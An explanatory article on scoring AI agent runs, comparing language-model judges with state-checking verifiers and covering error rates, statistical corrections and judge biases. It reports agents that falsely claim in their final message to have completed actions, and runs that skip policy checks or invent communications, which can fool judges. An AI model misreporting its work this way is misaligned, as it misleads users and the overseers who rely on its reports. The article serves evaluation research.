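# Language-model judges and independent verifiers: deciding whether an AI agent completed its task

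## How agent runs are scored: judges, preferences and verifiers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and a program that lets the model call tools, for example to query a database, edit a file, click a button or send a payment. The model reads what each tool returns and picks its next action, repeating this until it stops.

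After an agent attempts a task, someone has to decide whether it succeeded. Developers use these decisions to compare models by the share of tasks they complete, companies to catch failures in deployed agents, and some training methods to reward attempts that scored well. Evaluators can either have another language model read the record of the attempt and judge it, or check what the agent changed in its environment. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that benchmarks tend to check the changes while deployed services tend to use a model's judgment, and that practitioners treat the two methods as interchangeable.

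These ways of scoring a run can disagree. Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $40 back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and ends with "Your refund has been issued," but the shop's database has no record of a refund.

A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the end (papers also call it a trajectory, trial or episode). The transcript is the record of the run's messages, actions, tool results and screenshots. The final state is what the files, database or application contain when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same distinction, using a flight booking as an example. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

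Real agents often claim to have completed actions that they haven't. Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (35.6%), the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, but the tool history and the benchmark's score contradicted the claim. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, so the count is approximate, though human labels agreed with the classifications on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

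If the agent never called the refund tool, a careful reader can notice the missing call in the transcript. But if the tool returned "request accepted" and the payment failed a minute later, the transcript contains no sign of the failure.

### Judges, and where they came from

A judge is a language model prompted to read a run and return a verdict, score or preference. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic case as

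ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever else the prompt supplies (a list of criteria, a reference answer, a policy document) and ŷ is the verdict. Whatever the judge knows about this particular run comes in through x and C. Database records and workspace files stay outside unless someone puts them into the prompt. You and colleagues contrast this with judges that are themselves agents and can query a database or rerun a step before deciding. A judge that looks up the refund has better evidence than one that reads about it, even if the same model sits behind both.

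Judges come in two forms. A single-verdict judge reads one run and decides whether the agent completed the task, giving either a pass or fail or a score. A pairwise judge reads two runs at the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Its preference ranks the runs but doesn't establish whether either succeeded. For example, given one curt and one courteous kettle run, the judge may well prefer the courteous one, perhaps rightly, even though neither run got the customer's $40 refunded.

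The difference also applies to leaderboards, which often turn preferences into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such test, AA-Briefcase, in which agents produce business documents. Its main rating combines judges' preferences about analysis and presentation with pass rates on fixed criteria, and one reference model is set at 1,000. A model rated 1,400 tends to beat the reference model, but the rating does not show how many tasks the model being rated completed.

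Language-model judging began with chat answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for human votes on open-ended replies. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Where both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

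This is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a voter when the question is which answer people prefer. One of the questions asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and a better blog post is mostly one that readers like more. GPT-4 did worse at judging answers that could be plainly wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one such case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answer it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and then saw that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour longer answers and answers in a certain position, and raised the possibility that judges favour their own answers.

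Researchers then extended judging from chat to agents. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) trace this step to 2024, when He and colleagues used language models to decide whether web agents had finished their tasks, and Pan and colleagues found that their best judge matched a benchmark's rule-based scores 80.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues measured similar agreement for chat, but their result does not show that judges can tell whether an agent finished its task, because it concerns which answer people prefer.

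### Verifiers

A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a task's success condition was met. The simplest kind is the state check, a program that compares the final state with what the task required. For the kettle, one query would be enough to check whether the order has a $40 refund against it. Each task in tau2-bench comes with a gold annotation, a stored answer that includes the correct final database, and the benchmark compares the agent's database with it. AutomationBench-AA, another test that Artificial Analysis runs, scores office workflows across simulated business apps entirely with state checks.

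A verifier can be built from code or from language models. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define a verifier as a function that takes a goal and a run and returns a score, and they build theirs from language models that read screenshots. A verifier written in code can still rely on the agent's own account. For example, a ten-line script that searches the agent's last message for "refund has been issued" would mark the kettle run as a success.

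The evidence a procedure uses and when its criterion was set matter more. An independent verifier relies on evidence other than the agent's own account and applies a criterion fixed before the run. The database query qualifies, unlike the ten-line script. Rosset and colleagues' system comes fairly close. It drafts its criteria from the task alone, before processing the run, and gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, but it can still add criteria later, for instance for purchases nobody asked for. Even a screenshot shows only part of the final state. Anthropic notes that WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, checks the website's backend for an order, since a confirmation page could appear without one.

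An independent verifier can still be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements. Outcome validity holds when a positive result indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. They found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks involve requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

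### What "success" can hide

A single success label can conflate whether the agent completed the task, whether it followed the rules, and whether it worked properly. Suppose the customer gets her $40, but the agent never asked for the photo of the damage that the shop's policy required. The agent has completed the task but broken a rule. Or suppose the agent refunds a stranger first, notices the mistake, reverses the payment and then pays the right person. The final balances are correct, but a shop would not want its agent to work that way. If the policy allows no refund, the agent should politely refuse and leave the database unchanged.

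Researchers divide these questions differently. Im had two annotators label 120 runs separately for task correctness, policy compliance and what he calls commitment correctness, meaning that the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise. Lù and colleagues asked expert annotators whether each web run succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent kept repeating the same steps. Rosset and colleagues give each run a process score and an outcome label, which records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall it has no password for gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

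Agents may often reach the correct final state while breaching procedure. Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues, who examined runs that tau-bench had scored as successes and found breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks or invented communications, in 27% to 78% of them. A judge that fails such a run and a state check that passes it may both be right, because the judge is assessing the procedure and the state check only the result. Some benchmarks deliberately combine the two in one score. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for each objective the agent achieves, but gives zero for the whole task if the agent breaks any guardrail, which is a condition that held at the start and should still hold at the end.

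### The measures, on 100 invented runs

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a reference, either a state check or labels from human annotators. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and 60 are successes according to the reference.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Run failed | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge passed 16 of the 40 failed runs. These are false passes, and the false-pass rate is 16/40, or 40%. It failed 6 of the 60 successful runs. These are false fails, and the false-fail rate is 6/60, or 10%. Precision measures how far to trust a pass. Of the 70 runs the judge passed, 54 had succeeded, so precision is 77%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, 54/60 or 90%, which equals one minus the false-fail rate.

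A judge's precision falls as tasks get harder, even if its error rates stay the same. If only 20 of 100 runs succeeded, this judge would pass 18 of the successes and 32 of the failures, and its precision would drop to 36%.

Papers calculate false-pass rates with different denominators. Im reports a "false pass" figure of 39.9% of all runs for a judge on task correctness, so it isn't directly comparable to the 40% above. According to his human labels, about 43% of the runs failed on task correctness, which means the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures.

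Plain agreement in the table is 78%, the 54 shared passes plus the 24 shared fails. Some of that would arise by luck. The reference passes 60% of runs and the judge 70%, so two graders with those habits who ignored the runs entirely would still agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge covers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.52

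A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every run here would agree with the reference 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Im's two annotators agreed on 74.2% of their final independent labels for policy compliance, but their kappa was only 0.306, because both called most runs compliant and chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement.

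Some judges return a score or a degree of confidence along with the verdict, and the numbers above then depend on the threshold chosen to separate pass from fail. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn successful run scores higher than a randomly drawn failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judge in the table gives only pass or fail. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs, it ranks 1,296 correctly, ranks 96 the wrong way round and ties 1,008, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Advani, who looks for false claims of success, builds a finer score of suspicion from each verdict and its confidence. "Completed" at 0.9 confidence becomes 0.1, and "not completed" at 0.9 stays 0.9.

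### When a verdict could stand for the outcome

All of these measures depend on the quality of the reference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model may replace a human annotator, using only a modest set of human-labelled examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels, swaps one of them for the model's, and supports the replacement if agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully worse than among the humans alone. About 100 items are often enough.

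Passing such a test shows that the model labels runs as the human annotators do. If those annotators saw only the kettle transcript, with its "request accepted" and courteous ending, they would pass the run, and a judge that agreed with all of them would make the same mistake. The evidence shown to annotators therefore matters. Im showed his annotators the tool calls that changed the database, with their results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead includes a check that compares an agent's claim of success with an independent re-grade, which helps distinguish a false claim from a grading error.

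Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders who rely on a judge to provide evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people. A judge can be consistent and agree with people but still be inaccurate. This leaves open what would justify treating a judge's verdict as the outcome of a run.

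## Statistical theory: what a judge's pass rate says about the true success rate

A judge that reads all of an agent's runs yields a pass rate, but what developers want to know is the success rate. Let θ be the true success rate, q1 the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and q0 the share of failed runs that it fails. A fraction θ of runs succeed, and the judge passes q1 of those. The other 1 − θ fail, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of those. Over many runs the pass rate p therefore settles at

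p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

The judge in the table of 100 invented runs had q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.6. With a true success rate of θ = 0.6, the formula gives a pass rate of 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. This matches the judge's 70 passes and is ten percentage points above θ.

The judge's ten-point overstatement would change with the agent's true success rate, θ. A better agent gives the judge fewer failures to pass wrongly and more successes to fail wrongly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is 80% for this judge. The judge overstates the success rate of agents below that level and understates it for agents above it.

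A judge can look more accurate than it is if the true success rate in its test sample is near the point where its wrong passes and wrong failures cancel. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, compared its judge with human annotators on individual criteria. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. The overall pass rates were close, 71% for the judge and 73% for the annotators, because the sample was near the 67% or so at which these error rates cancel. With the same error rates, the judge would give a pass rate of about 31% to an agent that met only 20% of its criteria.

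### How far to trust one pass

By Bayes' rule, precision is q1·θ / p, so it depends heavily on the success rate. If a judge passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures, and half the runs succeed, its precision is 0.475/0.575, or about 83%. If only a tenth succeed, its precision is 0.095/0.275, or about 35%, because there are nine failures for every success and the judge wrongly passes nearly two of them.

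Fail verdicts become more reliable as tasks get harder. When half the runs succeed, 94% of this judge's fail verdicts are correct, and when a tenth succeed, 99% are. On a hard benchmark, it makes sense to use scarce human checks on the runs the judge passed.

This matters for calibration, which means measuring a judge's errors on runs that people have labelled. A team might find that 83% of passed runs were real successes and apply that figure to next month's passes. Lee and colleagues note that this fails if the success rate has changed. The rates q1 and q0 can still hold after such a change, as long as the judge treats successes and failures as before.

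### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the first formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge in the table, it gives (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 0.60, which is the true success rate.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is the judge's pass rate on successes minus its pass rate on failures. When J = 0, the judge passes both equally often, so the overall pass rate contains no information about θ and the correction divides by zero. When J is close to zero, the correction magnifies small errors. With J = 0.1, a fluctuation of two percentage points in the pass rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

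*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example of this with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. For Gemma's biology answers, the judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's score with error rates measured on Gemma's own answers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%.

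Even with a decent judge, the interval has to reflect uncertainty about the judge as well as about the agent. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected estimate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the number of judged runs, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, with small adjustments for small samples. Judging more runs shrinks only the first term. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

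The corrected estimate can be less precise than one made without the judge. With q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9, a true success rate of 50%, 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected interval is about ±10 points. Counting successes in 200 randomly chosen labelled runs would give about ±7 points. Even with a million judged runs, the corrected interval would be about ±9 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be at least about 85%. At 90%, the judge does better for success rates between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

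### When two agents change places

Suppose a judge has the same error rates for two agents. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

pA − pB = J·(θA − θB)

If J is positive and the judge has the same error rates on both agents' runs, the better agent still has the higher pass rate, though the gap between the agents shrinks. This is the best argument for using raw judge scores to rank agents.

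A judge's pass rates can rank two agents in the wrong order. In an invented example, agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 40%, and the judge passes 95% of each agent's successes. But B tends to end its failed runs with a confident "Your refund has been issued," so the judge passes 45% of B's failures and only 20% of A's. The overall pass rate is therefore 57.5% for A and 65% for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
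|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 57.5% | 65% |
| Corrected with a pooled false-pass rate of 32.5% | 40% | 52% |
| Corrected with each agent's own false-pass rate | 50% | 40% |

B is ahead on the raw scores, but this order is wrong. Correcting both scores with the average false-pass rate leaves B ahead and widens the gap from 7.5 to 12 points. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the order.

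Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error in general. If q1′, q0′ and J′ come from other runs, and q1 and q0 are the judge's true rates on this agent, the corrected estimate is off by

[ θ(q1 − q1′) + (1 − θ)(q0′ − q0) ] / J′

The error is −10 points for A and +12 for B. The order flips when the difference between the two errors exceeds the true gap. Here the errors differ by 22 points and the true gap is 10.

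In practice, the share of failed attempts that a judge passes varies between agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had three judges grade code changes from 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that runs a repository's tests to see whether a change fixes the issue. Depending on the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed between 7.5% and 95% of the failed changes, and GPT-6 Sol passed between 2% and 69%. On the same issues, the judges were more likely to pass a failed change if it came from a more capable agent.

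Li then compared 20 pairs of successive agent versions. The judges' raw scores misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. This result counts against the common practice of calibrating a judge once and reusing its error rates after each upgrade. The tests are themselves an imperfect reference, but their errors seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

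Fiedler's biology comparison went wrong in the same way. Gemma was really 4.8 points better than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so checking each model separately would have warned of the problem. In maths, that check would have given no warning because the difference in J was compatible with zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, although the two models were practically tied.

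Judge rankings are still useful, but they are less reliable when agents have similar success rates. In Li's data, the agents' success rates ran from 20% to 78%, and each judge's ranking of all 35 resembled the test-based one (Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, where 1 means identical order). Among the 20 version pairs, no judge confidently reversed a difference that the tests had established. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of task-oriented agents talking to simulated users, found that when two agents' verified pass rates differed by less than ten points, the judge's score favoured the agent with the lower pass rate in 31% of pairs. Developers choosing between two versions of an agent are usually comparing pass rates this close.

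Evaluators therefore have to check the calibration for each agent. Fiedler asks them to report q0, q1 and J for every model, the difference in J between models, and confidence intervals for all of these, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models. But each agent's rates are still averages over its runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-agent runs in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If an agent's tasks become longer, its old rates no longer apply.

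Ameur and colleagues prefer to correct the estimate with a random human audit of the runs under evaluation. A model predicts each run's outcome from the judge's verdict and features such as the run's length. People then label a random sample of runs, and the evaluator uses the model's errors on that sample to correct the average prediction. If each run had a 10% chance of an audit, each error counts ten times. The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the judge is poor, because the evaluator controls the sampling. In a partly simulated test with four agents, correction with one shared pair of error rates never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts, and the largest average error for any agent was 24.5 points. With random audits, the largest average error was under 0.3 points.

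### Asking again, and asking more judges

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to a judge reduces the randomness in its verdicts, but it doesn't correct a judge that usually gets a particular run wrong. If a judge passes a certain failed run 80% of the time, a majority vote over three calls passes it about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If it passes another failed run 20% of the time, the vote lowers that to about 10%. Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on each run even more likely, so the bias in the overall pass rate can grow or shrink, as Ameur and colleagues note.

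Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges score each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores were further from the human ratings than Qwen's. In Im's study of customer-service runs, a judge whose repeated judgments agreed 98.2% of the time matched the benchmark's own scores on only 56.2% of runs.

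Votes from different judges can do better if their errors differ. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a majority that is right 90% of the time. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority served as the right answer. The panel's effective number of independent votes is

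k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

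Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the figure of 2.2 may not carry over to agent runs. But agent runs add another problem, because every judge on a panel usually reads the same transcript. If the kettle refund failed after the tool returned "request accepted," all nine judges lack the same evidence, and there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

### What a win rate leaves out

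Neither a judge's preference for one run over another nor a win rate establishes that either run succeeded, as with the curt and courteous kettle runs. A judge may prefer agent A's runs to B's 70% of the time whether both agents always fail or both always succeed.

Calibration can't correct a judge's preference for the more courteous of two failed runs if people share that preference. Fiedler notes that the pass-rate formula also applies to preferences, with θ replaced by the share of comparisons in which people prefer A, so correcting the judge's win rate recovers the human win rate.

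### How many human labels a judge can save

If every agent needs fresh human labels, a judge's usefulness depends on how much it reduces the number needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this reduction for an evaluator who has a few human labels and any number of judge verdicts, and wants an unbiased estimate of a model's success rate.

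Prediction-powered inference estimates the true success rate by taking the judge's pass rate on many runs and adding the average of label minus verdict on the labelled runs. A refined version gives a weak judge less weight and, with the best weighting, is never less precise than using the labels alone. That is an advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction, but the method requires labelled runs that are representative of those under evaluation.

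Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can beat the refined version in this setting, and that the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes. Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation succeeds. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. A team that needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

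Consider an agent that succeeds on 90 of 100 runs and a judge that agrees with the truth on 90. In the best case, the judge catches all ten failures and wrongly fails ten successes, so half of its fail verdicts are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the labels give as much precision as 1.8 times as many labels would without the judge. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the truth on 90 runs, but it would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that at 90% agreement the pass rate can be ten points too high or too low, so raw scores are only sure to rank two agents correctly if the scores differ by more than 20 points.

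The theorem assumes pass-or-fail outcomes, labels on a uniformly random sample, and a method that treats the judge as a black box. It does not cover schemes that let a judge decide only some runs under a certified error limit. Its most important condition is that the judge's accuracy is no higher than the model's success rate. Dorner and colleagues defend this condition for tasks where judging is about as hard as doing. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Judges could make fewer mistakes than the model on many agent tasks, since looking up a refund is easier than handling the customer. The limit also does not apply when an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks and the judge is right 80% of the time. It applies mainly to strong agents on tasks that are hard to check.

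Measured savings have mostly been smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings from pass-or-fail judging stayed below a factor of two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on Zheng and colleagues' chat questions, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

Li found that judges help even less when comparing agents. Two agents often succeed and fail on the same tasks, and those tasks can't be used to tell which agent is better. On the expert-labelled web runs of Lù and colleagues, the judges could ideally multiply the effective number of labels by 1.64 on average when estimating a single agent's success rate, but only by 1.30 when estimating the difference between two agents. In the coding comparisons, where people labelled both versions' runs on 80 tasks, adding the judge narrowed the confidence interval by 5%.

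## Controlled experiments: what changes a judge's verdict

A judge's error rates can differ from one agent to the next, and controlled experiments help explain why. The experimenter holds the quality of the work fixed, changes one other thing, such as the order of two answers, and checks whether the verdict changes. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two summaries can't change which one is better. If a judge names a different winner after the swap, experimenters can therefore tell without human labels that it was wrong at least once.

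Other experiments deliberately change the quality of the work and check whether the verdict changes with it. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages a copy of a good answer by cutting sentences or altering numbers, then asks a judge to choose between the copy and the original. *trajectory-judge* (2026) applies the same idea to agent runs, which the experimenters built in a way that determines the correct labels.

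These experiments can show that something causes errors, but not how often it does so in practice. Experimenters often use closely matched pairs, where a small influence can change the verdict, and the errors they plant may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own mistakes. A stable verdict also doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge that passes every run never changes its verdict.

### Order of presentation

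In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found position bias and dealt with it by judging each pair of answers twice, once in each order. According to KC, Wang and colleagues measured the bias systematically across several judges and found that an answer's position changed its win rate by up to 25 percentage points.

Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the most consistent, GPT-OSS-120b, contradicted itself on about 24% of pairs, and the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 53%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of answer pairs for three smaller judges.

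The direction of position bias depends partly on where the prompt places the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second summary in both orders for 26% and the first for 7%. Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Judges also differ on the same test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second for 68 and the first for 38.

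Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish two summaries by quality. The data fit this explanation, but the evidence is indirect, since the pairs on which judges gave contradictory verdicts were barely more similar in wording than the rest.

The evidence on agent runs is thinner, and the effects look smaller. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that in one training run a judge preferred the agent run shown first about 60% of the time. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that compares two coding agents using their transcripts and a separate written review of each. They swapped the order for two pairings, one of them between Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The part of the average score that depended on order was at most 0.04, while the gap between Opus and Haiku ranged from 0.37 to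 0.51. These are averages over a small set of tasks, so reversals on individual tasks could have cancelled out. The written reviews may also have made the judge less sensitive to order.

Single-verdict judges have no pair to swap, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a scoring prompt can still affect their scores.

Judging each pair in both orders removes any systematic advantage for the first or second position, but requires twice as many judgments. Showing each pair once in random order is also fair on average, but the bias becomes noise in the individual verdicts. Neither method helps much when the judge contradicts itself on a pair, because swapping the order reveals an error but not which verdict was wrong.

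When Zarei and colleagues asked judges simply which summary was better, allowing "equal" as an answer increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations, often because the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Disagreement fell when the judge could call a tie and also wrote an analysis of each summary, criterion by criterion, before comparing them. Together, these steps cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either one. But the improvement came largely from judges calling ties in both orders. They named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called most of the others ties.

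The verdicts that do stay the same after a swap rarely contradict one another. A judge could prefer summary A to B, B to C and C to A, which would make any ranking meaningless. Such cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries where a judge picked a consistent winner for every pair.

### Length and layout

Zheng and colleagues also documented the preference for longer answers in 2023. When Zarei and colleagues set no limit on the length of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the pairs on which the judges chose a winner. They then set a target of 10% of the article's length, and a program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model until it came close enough. After that, the longer summary won 57%.

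The fall from 74% to 57% can't be cleanly attributed to length, because longer summaries have room for more facts and the repeated revisions may also have changed what the summaries covered. KC isolated length better by padding answers with repeated sentences, which makes them longer and strictly worse. The small judge Qwen2.5-7B preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, with only 40 comparisons per language. Plain repetition therefore usually didn't sway this judge, at least in English, but new, irrelevant material might well be more persuasive.

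Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ratings won't necessarily reveal a preference for length, because people may share it. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated longer summaries more highly.

For agent runs, KC defines an equivalent test that appends redundant steps to a correct run, but gives no results for it. The judges of web agents discussed earlier recognised far fewer successes among the longest runs, perhaps because long transcripts are harder to follow, so it would be unsafe to assume that judges favour longer runs.

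Layout should affect a judge's verdict even less than length does. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to three sets of written responses without changing the words, then tested four judges on them. On two of the three sets, the judges' average scores were lowest on these layout tests, lower even than on paraphrased text. But each test used only ten samples, and the scores measure agreement with the expected label, so they include mistakes that a judge would have made on the original layout. Comparing each judge's verdicts before and after the change would isolate the effect of layout better.

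Dev and colleagues had a model edit 16 agent transcripts so that the agent broke the scoring rules, and people corrected most of the edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of the 16 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11. The researchers did not test whether cosmetic changes to a transcript would alter the judges' verdicts.

Keeping answers the same length is practical for summaries, where a program can count words. It's harder for agent runs, which may be long because the task needed many steps or because the agent repeated steps without making progress. Evaluators can standardise transcript layout more easily, because software usually generates the text the judge reads.

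### A judge's own model and its relatives

Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility that judges favour their own answers. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) credits Panickssery and colleagues (2024) with the stronger demonstration. They found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and tended to prefer them. Models that were better at recognising their outputs favoured them more, and further training in recognition increased both their accuracy and their preference.

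A strong model that answers most questions correctly should often prefer its own answers, so this preference alone doesn't prove bias. Even a preference for its own wrong answers may have another cause, since the questions a model gets wrong are also the ones it finds hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

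With such controls, the effect shrinks and varies. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. The paper also describes an experiment on four families of open models in which no judge scored its own output. The judges still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, so a rule that only stops a model from judging itself would not prevent this bias.

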